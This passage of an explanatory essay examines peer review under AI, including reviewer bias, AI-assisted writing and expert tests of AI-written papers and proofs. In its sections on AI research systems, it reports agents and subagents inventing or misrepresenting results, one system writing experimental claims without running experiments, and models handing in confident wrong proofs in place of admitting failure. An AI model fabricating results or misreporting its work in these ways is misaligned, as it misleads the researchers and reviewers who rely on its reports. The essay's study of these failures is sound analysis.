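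Other studies of training are not much more encouraging. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly help reviewers detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although the results varied a lot between trials.

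Giving reviewers specific things to look for may work better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers using an online checklist detected inadequate reporting of clinical trials more accurately than the journals' usual process did. But according to Cochrane, emailing reviewers a reminder to consult a checklist probably has little or no effect.

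### The same methods with different results

How hard reviewers look for errors depends partly on what the paper found. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. Reviewers rated the methods higher when the results were positive. The manuscripts accidentally contained a technical inconsistency, which was noticed by about 71% of the reviewers who saw negative results but only 25% of those who saw positive ones. These percentages are rough because Mahoney divided the reviewers into five small groups.

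A larger trial by Emerson and colleagues found the same pattern. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes how 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each assessed one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Of the reviewers who read the positive version, 97% recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who read the other. Those who read the positive version also scored its methods section higher, though the methods were identical in both, and found about half as many of the planted errors (0.41 on average, compared with 0.85).

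The preference for positive results may be weaker in other fields. The science blogger Neuroskeptic describes a later experiment with reviewers at a psychology conference, in which positive results had an advantage but not a huge one.

This bias favours invented results, because someone who makes up a finding can choose a positive one. It also makes consistency checks a weaker safeguard. Mahoney's reviewers could spot an inconsistency, but most missed it when the paper reported a positive result.

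### What can hoaxes tell us?

Hoaxes are the best-known evidence against peer review, but they are much weaker evidence than these experiments. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately nonsensical article about quantum gravity in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies. It was one article in one journal, and it did not test peer review because the editors had not sent it to outside reviewers.

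In 2005 three students at MIT released SCIgen, a program that assembles computer-science papers from stock phrases using fixed grammatical rules. A conference accepted one of its papers without reviewing it. The computer scientist Cyril Labbé later found more than 120 SCIgen papers in published conference proceedings. Their sentences are grammatical but make no sense together, so anyone in the field who read one of these papers should have noticed the problem. Some conferences therefore published papers that nobody had properly read. We can't calculate reviewers' error rate from this count, because we don't know how many SCIgen papers other conferences rejected.

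John Bohannon's 2013 hoax for *Science* came closest to an experiment on this question. He sent versions of a fake paper about an anti-cancer substance from lichen, with obvious flaws in its methods, to 304 open-access journals. By the time he published, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. But he sent no sound paper for comparison and didn't send the fake to subscription journals, so the result cannot show that reviewers can't tell good papers from bad or that open-access journals are worse. Bohannon had also made the English slightly awkward by machine-translating the text into French and back, so polished writing was evidently not what got the paper accepted.

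### How often do two panels agree?

Reviewers also often disagree with each other. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees assess the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on 43. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and the other committee rejected about half of those.

If the two committees had accepted the same numbers of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64, so they did better than chance, but not by much. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the first experiment, later found that reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but did among rejected ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

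Much of this disagreement was probably about whether a paper was new or important enough. Two reviewers who agree that a proof is valid can still disagree about whether it is interesting. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well reviewers judge soundness, but it shows that acceptance by one panel is fairly weak evidence of overall quality.

### What did good writing use to tell a reviewer?

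Reviewers who find it hard to judge the evidence directly can look for indirect signs, and good writing used to be a reasonable one. Economists call this kind of sign a costly signal. In 1973 Michael Spence explained how employers could use a university degree to identify good workers even if students learned nothing useful, as long as the degree was harder to get for people who would be bad at the job.

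Suppose authors will spend up to ten days writing a polished manuscript because it is more likely to be accepted. An author who did the research carefully knows what happened at each step and can write it up well in five days, but one who did it badly needs fifteen, because they have to hide gaps and explain things they don't understand. Only the careful author will bother, so reviewers can use polish to tell which kind of author wrote the paper. This depends on the difference in writing time. If a language model can polish either manuscript in an hour, both authors will use it and reviewers can no longer tell them apart by polish.

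In practice the signal was never perfect. Suppose 30% of submissions are sound, and that 90% of the sound papers are polished but only 30% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 papers, 270 are sound and polished and 210 are unsound and polished. The probability that a polished paper is sound is

270 / (270 + 210) = 56%

Seeing that a paper is well written therefore raises the reviewer's estimate from 30% to 56%. Now suppose that AI raises the share of polished papers to 95% among sound ones and 90% among unsound ones. There are then 285 polished sound papers and 630 polished unsound ones, and the probability is

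285 / (285 + 630) = 31%

The likelihood ratio has fallen from 3 to about 1.06, so polish is now almost no evidence that a paper is sound. A reviewer who still assumes a ratio of 3 will overestimate a polished paper's chance of being sound by a factor of nearly two.

Bad writing also becomes a weaker sign that a paper is unsound. Before AI, 30 of the 520 unpolished papers were sound (6%), compared with 15 of 85 (18%) afterwards. Rejecting badly written papers without reading them used to remove more than half of submissions while losing few sound ones. Now it removes less than a tenth, and a larger share of the rejected papers are sound.

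### Preprints before and after language models

Real papers show some evidence of this change. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints posted to three repositories between January 2018 and June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts, then used the differences in word choice to identify later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write.

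Researchers posted more papers after they first showed signs of using a model, relative to similar researchers who showed none. The increase was 36% on arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

Kusumegi and colleagues then measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to end up in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared with promotional language, and in the scores reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024.

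The measure of complexity is close to the opposite of fluency, since long words and sentences are harder to read. Prose that sounded learned and sophisticated lost its value, but plain, clear writing may not have.

Kusumegi and colleagues say that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research, but their data support a more limited conclusion. They measured quality by reviewers' decisions, so if the language had fooled the reviewers, these papers would have done well. The reviewers may have noticed the weak research despite the language, or they may have recognised the style and disliked it. The detection method could also explain part of the reversal. It misses authors who heavily edit a model's output, so the papers it catches probably come disproportionately from authors who took less care. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown cause and effect. Their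 data also end before the first reasoning models, and current models write far better than the ones these authors used.

### Authors who write in a second language

Some of the papers that AI polishes were already sound. In the invented example, 30 of the 300 sound papers lacked polish before AI and only 15 lack it afterwards. Many of these unpolished papers presumably came from researchers who did good work but had to describe it in a foreign language. Their difficulty with English had nothing to do with the quality of their research, so a reviewer who used good English as a signal of quality treated them unfairly.

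Non-native English speakers also seem to have gained the most from language models. Kusumegi and colleagues estimated who was a native speaker from names and institutions, a crude method. Output rose by 43–89%, depending on the repository, for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia, and by 24–46% for researchers with names classed as Caucasian at institutions in English-speaking countries.

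These gains make it harder to defend a general suspicion of AI-written prose. In *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a group of reviewers pledge to turn down papers whose text appears to be mostly AI-generated. They argue that such text gives a reviewer less reason to assume that the claims reflect the authors' own judgement. This is a fair point, and they concede that AI-written text is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were. But the pledge will also affect researchers who did all the work themselves and used a model only for the English.

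AI-assisted writing is too common to mark out a small group of papers as suspect. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated from changes in word frequency that, by September 2024, language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics papers.

### Why ask for clearer writing now?

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) raised its standard for writing on 28 August 2026, which may seem odd if anyone can produce good prose. Its earlier guidance for editors covered whether the evidence was "accurate, convincing and clear" and whether some readers would be interested in the findings. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* now also require a paper to communicate its findings clearly to its intended audience, and specify that this audience is human.

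The journal's most important criterion is whether a paper's claims have enough support. Reviewers judge this separately from clarity, which the journal doesn't treat as evidence that a paper is right. The journal tells them to judge presentation problems by how much they prevent a reader from understanding the work. A reviewer who can't work out how the authors ran an experiment can't judge whether it supports the conclusion, so clear writing makes errors easier to find, though it doesn't show whether there are any.

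The criteria also say that a paper written entirely by AI with little human involvement is unlikely to be clear enough, at least with current systems. Models can write smooth sentences, so the editors presumably mean that these papers don't make clear what the authors found or why it matters. That would fit the breaks in argument that *Science or Slop?* found in AI-generated papers.

### More papers to review

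Reviewers now face many more papers. arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then about two to double again. Boboris says that AI tools are helping to drive the increase. arXiv's moderators used to be able to restrict anyone who submitted far more papers than one person could obviously write, but nobody is sure where that limit is now.

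Together, this growth and the loss of polish as a signal greatly increase the number of papers that a reviewer can't dismiss at a glance. In the invented example, 480 of 1,000 papers were polished before AI. If submissions double and 91.5% are polished, that number rises to 1,830, almost four times as many.

Conferences have tried to find more reviewers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Committees can't keep growing this fast without taking on less experienced reviewers. ACL Rolling Review, the main reviewing service for research on language processing, has decided to limit submissions instead. According to its *ACL sustainable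 reviewing policy* (2026), it received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record. Since October, each submission has had to come with a qualified person who will review or help run the process. Papers without one enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer rely on good writing may give more weight to the reputation of the authors and their institutions. That would cancel some of the benefit AI has brought to less established researchers. Reviewers do respond to reputation. In an experiment by Kanu Okike and colleagues, which Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige* describes, reviewers for an orthopaedics journal assessed an invented paper attributed to distinguished surgeons. When the names were visible, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68%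 when the names were hidden.

Hiding authors' names removes this bias, but it is becoming harder to combine with other reforms. TMLR's editors announce in *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) that from January 2027 they will interview some authors before sending their papers to reviewers. They will also relax the anonymity rules so that authors can submit working tools that the public can use. Reviewers will then more often know whose work they are judging.

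## What did experts find when they examined AI-written papers?

Papers by early AI research systems often contained invented results. In a careful test in mid-2026, newer agents ran real experiments and did not misreport them, but still drew conclusions the experiments could not support. Both findings come from small numbers of papers, nearly all in machine learning, where an agent can do a whole experiment on a computer. They are weak evidence about fields such as medicine, where an agent can write up a trial but cannot carry it out alone.

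### A paper that passed review

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Workshops usually take preliminary work and are easier to get into than the main conference. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2025) describes the system that wrote the papers. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes several versions of an experiment, runs them, discards or repairs the ones that crash, and develops the most promising. It then plots the results and writes the manuscript.

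Nobody edited the code or the text, but people chose what to submit. The system generated about forty ideas, and the researchers picked three. They ran the system several times on each idea and submitted the best manuscript. One criterion was whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea, according to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the account of the project that *Nature* published a year later. The researchers had therefore already removed some of the failures that reviewers can't see.

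The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which was above the average acceptance threshold. Another received 3, 7 and 4, and the third received 3, 3 and 3, according to Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*. Sakana withdrew the highest-scoring paper, as agreed beforehand, so the organisers never made the usual final assessment. They could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage, as Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges, but they later said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

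The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If three typical papers each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. One acceptance in three attempts shows that the system could produce a workshop-level paper, which is what the researchers wanted to find out, but not that it usually did.

The successful paper reported a negative result. It was about whether neural networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as arithmetic expressions they have not seen. The system added a training penalty that discouraged the network's representation of the input from changing much from one symbol to the next. The penalty did not help and sometimes made training harder.

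Yamada and colleagues reviewed the paper themselves and found several errors in the text. One caption misinterpreted a graph. Another figure showed one kind of network clearly outperforming another, which contradicted the paper's claim. The paper also credited a well-known network design, the LSTM, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow, although Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had published it in 1997.

The most serious problem was in the code. The training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, so many of the supposedly new expressions had already appeared in training. A reviewer with only the manuscript could not have found this. Yamada and colleagues still considered the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop, which seems generous for a paper about generalisation with so much overlap between its training and test data.

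One of the two published reviews shows how an unclear paper can pass peer review. Yamada and colleagues warned that readers might think the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, which are its running memory of the sequence, when it applied to the representation of the input. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made this mistake when summarising it, but reported fairly high confidence in the review. In the other published review, the reviewer gave the paper a 6 and reported low confidence. Neither review mentioned the figure that contradicted the text.

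Sakana's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. Lu and colleagues list underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

### Invented numbers and missing experiments

An independent test of the first version of the AI Scientist found much worse problems. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran it with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They asked it to find ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They gave it a working experiment to modify and two starting ideas, and it generated ten more.

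Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The system wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those papers contained incorrect or invented numbers. Some also had missing figures or repeated sections, and one contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The papers cited a median of five sources. The system labelled all twelve ideas novel, including micro-batching, a standard technique.

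One experiment concerned cross-validation, which tests a model by dividing the data into parts and holding out each part in turn. Using more parts takes more computation. The system was supposed to test a method that chooses the number of parts, *e*, as it runs by trying values from 2 to 5. Its code kept *e* at 2 throughout and never reran the standard method for comparison. The resulting paper made the new method look more accurate than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible because the method can only save energy. A specialist might have noticed the impossible result in the paper, but would have needed the code to find the cause.

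Another paper reported success in making an algorithm more energy-efficient, but its own numbers gave reason to doubt that conclusion. Training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, while memory use had gone up. The paper did not discuss whether the one-second difference could be due to chance.

Beel and colleagues compared the AI-written papers to the work of a student rushing to meet a deadline. Each paper cost about $6 and took about three and a half hours of human work.

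A larger comparison of early systems found the same kinds of failure. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed et al., 2026) turned eight prize-winning machine-learning papers into research tasks and gave them to six systems, most of which used GPT-4o or other models of that period. Three of the 48 attempts produced nothing, and eight produced papers that were too short. AI reviewers accepted 10 of the remaining 37, and three people with research experience in machine learning then reviewed each of those.

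The human reviewers mostly recommended rejection. They found contradictory claims about speed, duplicate tables and references to content that didn't exist. One accepted paper, from a system called AI Researcher, still had placeholders such as "[Dataset Name]" instead of experimental details and described a component that wasn't in the code.

In *MLReplicate*, human reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of all their evaluations, according to the results section. The abstract describes this figure as the share of "accepted automated reviews" with such claims, which could be misread as 59% of the accepted papers, though a share of ten papers can't be 59%. Thirty evaluations can't give exactly 59% either, since 17 would be 57% and 18 would be 60%, so the number of usable answers was probably not thirty. If there were about 18 positive answers, they could have come from as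 few as six papers or from all ten.

The researchers also told the reviewers that every paper was AI-generated, to keep them from being too charitable. Knowing this may have made the reviewers more likely to suspect fabrication.

Even so, the reviewers seem to have missed some unsupported claims. One of the systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running experiments, so any new experimental result in them must be ungrounded. Yet reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest rate for any system. The rate was 59% for Agent Laboratory, which did run experiments, and 100% for AI Researcher. CycleResearcher also wrote more fluently than the others and received slightly better ratings.

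CycleResearcher had at most three of the ten papers, so this result could be chance, but we would also expect it if reviewers notice fabrication mainly when the writing is careless. Gaddipati and colleagues note that the cheapest system, CycleResearcher, did better than the most expensive one, and they conclude that design matters more than computing power. But CycleResearcher saved money by skipping the experiments, so its better ratings are poor evidence that its design was better for research.

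### Starting from a real paper

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these problems by giving a later system a narrower task. They compare the system to a student who has just joined a laboratory. It receives a published paper and its code, identifies a weakness, tries to improve the method and writes up the result. A coding agent writes the programs and separate software runs them, so the system has real results to report.

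The researchers used three published papers, two of which Miyai had co-written, so they knew the subject well when they checked the output. They also submitted papers to Agents4Science, a conference for AI-driven research. An AI reviewer scored the papers well above those of earlier systems, but the researchers and the conference's reviewers still found important problems.

They warn that a system can raise its review scores without improving the research. The other risks they report include inadequate citation, misinterpreted results and descriptions of things that had not happened. Access to real results therefore does not prevent unsupported claims, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found.

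The design creates another risk because the system keeps modifying its method, for up to 50 rounds, until it beats the original. Suppose a useless modification has a 5% chance of appearing to beat the original by luck. Fifty independent tries would then produce at least one apparent improvement 92% of the time. Every number in the resulting paper could be real, but a reader who saw only the successful version would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence. Human researchers can make the same mistake, but they rarely try 50 versions in a few days.

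### Good engineering and weak research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test so far, which they call a shadow evaluation, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not find the answers online. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months trying to answer the same questions, and they graded the agents' attempts as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

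The first question was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors.

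The agents did the engineering without help, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the surrounding software. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and provided code that reproduced their results. The researchers read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. Before the test, six of the twelve colleagues they surveyed had expected fabricated results.

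The main agents delegated work to subagents, and five times a subagent made up or misrepresented a result. The main agents had instructions to double-check this work, and they caught all five errors before the final draft. This suggests that checking against the files works, even when another AI agent does the checking.

The experts nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. In the second paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The experiments were real, but they covered only a few of the possible signals.

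The paper also recommended its own detector, which Nguyen considered essentially a copy of earlier methods. The detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper reported that the detector beat two existing methods, but only on the artificial changes, and the agent had written its own versions of those methods even though the original code was public.

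The personality paper had a different weakness. Its agent trained models on text that showed a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the measure could make the method look more effective than it was. The reviewer, David Africa, also objected that the agent had chosen the traits without a clear reason. He was surprised, though, that training a model on the style of harmful answers did not make it behave harmfully in general.

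Both agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to the experts' early ideas, but abandoned the best ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than four days left. Both finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent.

AI reviewers told the agents about many of the problems that the experts later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. This made the papers more honest but harder to read, and both experts complained about the writing. Africa found the prose so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. Unlike the invented drug trial, these papers had real experiments behind them but no smooth story to make them persuasive.

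The task may have contributed to the weak conclusions. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed to answer the question, so a negative result was the obvious thing to write up. A human researcher with four days left would probably have tried another approach first.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written both. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have influenced how they designed and interpreted the test. However, the reviewers' specific criticisms, such as that a few failed attempts cannot show that something is impossible, don't depend on any of this.

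A repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had much the same outcome. This time the agent used a real dataset that had changed over time or between settings, but it again ran experiments that were too small and reported a negative result. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a later test of five agent-written papers, found a similar pattern, with high ratings for correctness and low ones for novelty and clarity. Those ratings came from AI reviewers, so they are weaker evidence than the experts' reports.

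### A disputed idea in physics

In theoretical physics there may be no experiment to check. In 2025 the physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea, he said, came from GPT-5. Standard quantum mechanics is linear, which means that adding two solutions of its basic equation gives another solution. Hsu examined when a nonlinear version would be compatible with relativity. He used a method that follows a quantum state through spacetime slice by slice and requires the result not to depend on the choice of slices.

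Another physicist, Jonathan Oppenheim, objected that this condition tests whether a theory is local, meaning that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings, and has little to do with whether it is linear. If he is right, every line of the calculation could be correct and the paper would still not answer its question. Looking for contradictions would not expose such a mistake. Someone has to know the subject well enough to ask whether the condition tests linearity, and specialists can disagree about that.

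Experts reviewing the AI-written proof about primitive sets only had to check whether it was valid, because Erdős and his colleagues had stated decades earlier exactly what needed proving. When a model chooses the criterion as well as doing the calculation, experts have to check both.

### Which failures could a careful reader have seen?

The failures in these papers fall into several types, which differ in what a reviewer needs in order to find them.

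| Type of failure | Example | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished or contradictory text | "Conclusions Here"; a figure that contradicts a claim | The paper |
| Conclusion broader than the evidence | No signal can work because a few did not | The paper |
| Unsuitable measure or data | Counting cheerful words after training on cheerful text | The paper and some knowledge of the field |
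| Known idea presented as new, or wrongly credited | Micro-batching; the LSTM | Earlier literature |
| Code that doesn't match the description | *e* fixed at 2 | The code |
| Overlap between training and test data | About 57% in the workshop paper | The code or data |
| Invented or misplaced result | A number that no experiment produced | The data and a record of the runs |
| Result chosen from many attempts | One success in 50 versions | A record of all the runs |

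A careful reader could have found the first two types of failure, and usually the third, from the text alone. These include most of what the experts objected to in the shadow evaluations, some of the worst failures in *MLReplicate*, and several errors in the workshop paper. They got past reviewers because nobody looked closely enough, or because the reviewer was another AI system.

The types are not perfectly separate. An invented number sometimes contradicts another number in the paper, and a paper may describe its data well enough for a reader to suspect an overlap.

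*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an audit, Luo and colleagues detected hidden flaws in AI research with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% when they also had the files from the research.

Failures that show in the text are probably also the easiest for developers to remove. AI Scientist-v2 already used a model to compare figures with their captions, though the model missed the errors in the workshop paper. A better check would have caught the misread graph, but the overlap in the data would have remained.

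## How do errors survive in AI-written proofs, and what does computer checking rule out?

Most readers don't check every line of a written proof. They use a first impression to decide how closely to read, and AI-written proofs tend to make a good impression whether or not they are right. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step, but somebody still has to confirm that the theorem it checked is the one the paper claims.

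### The smell of a proof

Experienced mathematicians sense whether a proof is convincing well before they check its steps. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call this the proof's "smell". They argue that it has worked reasonably well for human authors because mathematicians with good intuition mostly write proofs that are correct or that they can fix, and those without it usually make enough superficial mistakes to put a reader on guard.

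The smell also depends on whether a proof explains why its conclusion holds. A good proof makes clear which step resolves the main difficulty, which ideas are new and which calculations are routine. Klowden and Tao argue that such a proof is also more likely to survive an error. One misplaced sign can ruin a long calculation, but the author can probably repair it if the overall strategy is clear and similar strategies have worked before. Trusting a well-explained proof was therefore reasonable, and referees increasingly had to do so, because papers in some fields routinely run to more than a hundred pages and only the most important ones reliably get a line-by-line check.

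Developers train language models to write text that resembles correct human proofs, so a model can avoid surface faults and still make deep errors. According to Klowden and Tao, AI-written mathematics can look flawless and still contain a false claim such as "all odd numbers are prime", which fails for 9 = 3 × 3. A person who believed this would never have learned enough to write the rest of the paper. Skilful use of advanced ideas is therefore good evidence that a human author has the basics right, but much weaker evidence that a model does.

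Models have improved a great deal since Klowden and Tao wrote this in March 2026, so AI-written proofs are more trustworthy on average. But readers still can't rely on how a proof looks to judge whether it is correct, because the remaining mistakes can look just like correct steps.

A proof's smell can also make readers doubt it when it is correct. Klowden and Tao expect AI to produce "odorless" proofs, which may pass every formal test but give little insight. They mention Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solutions to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which were correct but contained redundant and inexplicable steps. The raw proof of Erdős Problem 1196 that Lichtman found so poor was also correct.

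### Wrong proofs instead of "I don't know"

Mathematicians who get stuck on a problem usually don't write a paper about it, but *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually hand in a proof anyway when tested on research-level problems. The current version of the test has 77 problems, and the mathematicians who wrote them classify 23 as open research questions. Models can search the web and run mathematical software. Each problem's author then grades the proof from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote it.

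In the latest results, GPT-5.4 completely solved an estimated 49% of the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 32% each. Newer models have since overtaken all four, and a bug cut short a few of the OpenAI runs, so these scores are probably low.

When the models failed, their answers almost never included an admission of failure. The models produced convincing but incorrect proofs, often relying on theorems that don't exist. One would expect this from training that rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues described it. Graders found a fundamental misunderstanding of a mathematical concept in 10% of all the solutions.

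A model's proofs are less trustworthy when it submits one for every problem, even those it hasn't solved. Suppose a model fully solves 49 problems out of 100 and submits a proof for all 100. Then 49% of its proofs are complete. If it instead reported having no proof for half of the problems it failed, that share would rise to 66%, although the model would be no better at mathematics.

A correct final answer is also an unreliable sign of a correct proof. Many problems had follow-up questions with a definite answer, such as a number, and GPT-5.4 scored 75% on these. The follow-ups may be easier than the main problems, but models can sometimes get the right answer by a shortcut without solving the problem.

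Grading such proofs is hard even for experts. When Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the same solutions, the graders gave the same score 56% of the time and came within one point of each other 90% of the time. Specialists have also changed their minds about AI-written proofs they first judged favourably. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at a set of research problems called First Proof. It initially thought one attempt was likely to be correct, but had to reconsider after other mathematicians criticised it.

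### Do AI-written proofs have a smell of their own?

If AI-written proofs had a recognisable style, mathematicians might learn to judge them by it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, looked for one by asking three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek textbook that builds geometry and number theory from a short list of definitions and assumptions. Each proof could cite only what came earlier in the book. They then compared the citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

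Li and colleagues measure similarity by dividing the number of items both proofs cite by the number that at least one cites. If Heath cites four items, the model cites five and three are shared, the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. Separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of 0.68 with each other but only 0.37 with Heath. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Heath's. Li and colleagues call the AI proofs' style "building from the ground up".

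Some of the difference arises because Heath leaves many obvious steps unstated, while the models were told to list everything they used. Opus followed the same route as Heath in about 68% of cases, differing only in how much detail it cited, and took a different route in about 27%. The style still makes the proofs harder for readers, because a proof that goes back to basics is longer and mentions fewer of the results an expert would recognise. Heath's proofs average 314 words and Opus's average 568.

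An AI checker, corrected by two experts, found errors in 26 of the 1,395 proofs by Opus, or about 2%. Before the experts' corrections, there were 29 suspected errors. The AI checker had first accepted 11 of these as valid alternative proofs. Only a separate check for impossible diagrams, such as one in which the stated positions of the points contradict each other, caught them. Each sentence of such a proof can look correct even though no figure fits all of them.

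Errors were most common in propositions with long human proofs. Four propositions had errors in two of the three runs, and none had errors in all three. If errors had fallen at random, we would expect an average of only about 0.5 propositions to have errors in two runs, so some propositions were clearly harder than others.

The same checks found no errors in the proofs by two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, though the published results for these models come from the AI checker alone. This is a real improvement, but the models have probably seen many versions of Euclid's proofs in their training text, which they would not have for a new theorem.

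### One wrong sign and three withdrawn papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. An unreleased model produced the results, using on average about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company withdrew three manuscripts less than a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error and the other two used a construction that depended on it.

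One of the three was about Weil classes, a well-known test case for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about which features of a geometric space come from polynomial equations. In the history file of its repository, OpenAI traced the error to a wrong sign. Mathematicians often have to choose a sign convention, such as whether a clockwise turn counts as positive or negative, and either choice works if the author sticks to it. The paper gave the sign as +1, but it was −1 under the paper's own convention.

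The proof relied on a theorem that applies only when a certain count is zero, and the count came out as zero only because of the sign error. As an invented illustration, the expression 6 − 6*s* is 0 if *s* is +1 but 12 if *s* is −1. Once the sign was corrected, the theorem no longer applied, and the rest of the argument failed because it depended on that theorem. The results of the two dependent papers were also left unproved, even if their own reasoning was correct, because they had assumed the result of the failed proof.

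Anyone could have found this inconsistency by comparing the paper's convention with its calculation, yet the readers who saw the manuscript before its release missed it. One reason may be that "+1" looks as ordinary as "−1", so a reader has to remember the convention and work out the sign again. Another may be that the mistake gave the result the argument needed. When a count should be zero and comes out as zero, nobody has a reason to look for an error.

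The withdrawals don't show that the theorems are false, and somebody may still find another way to prove them.

### How many errors might remain?

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math* four days after it appeared. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech et al. describe as normal in frontier mathematics. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%.

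Seventeen proofs with known problems are few for a release of this size, but these came to light within four days, and many of the papers would take a specialist weeks to read. Lance Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

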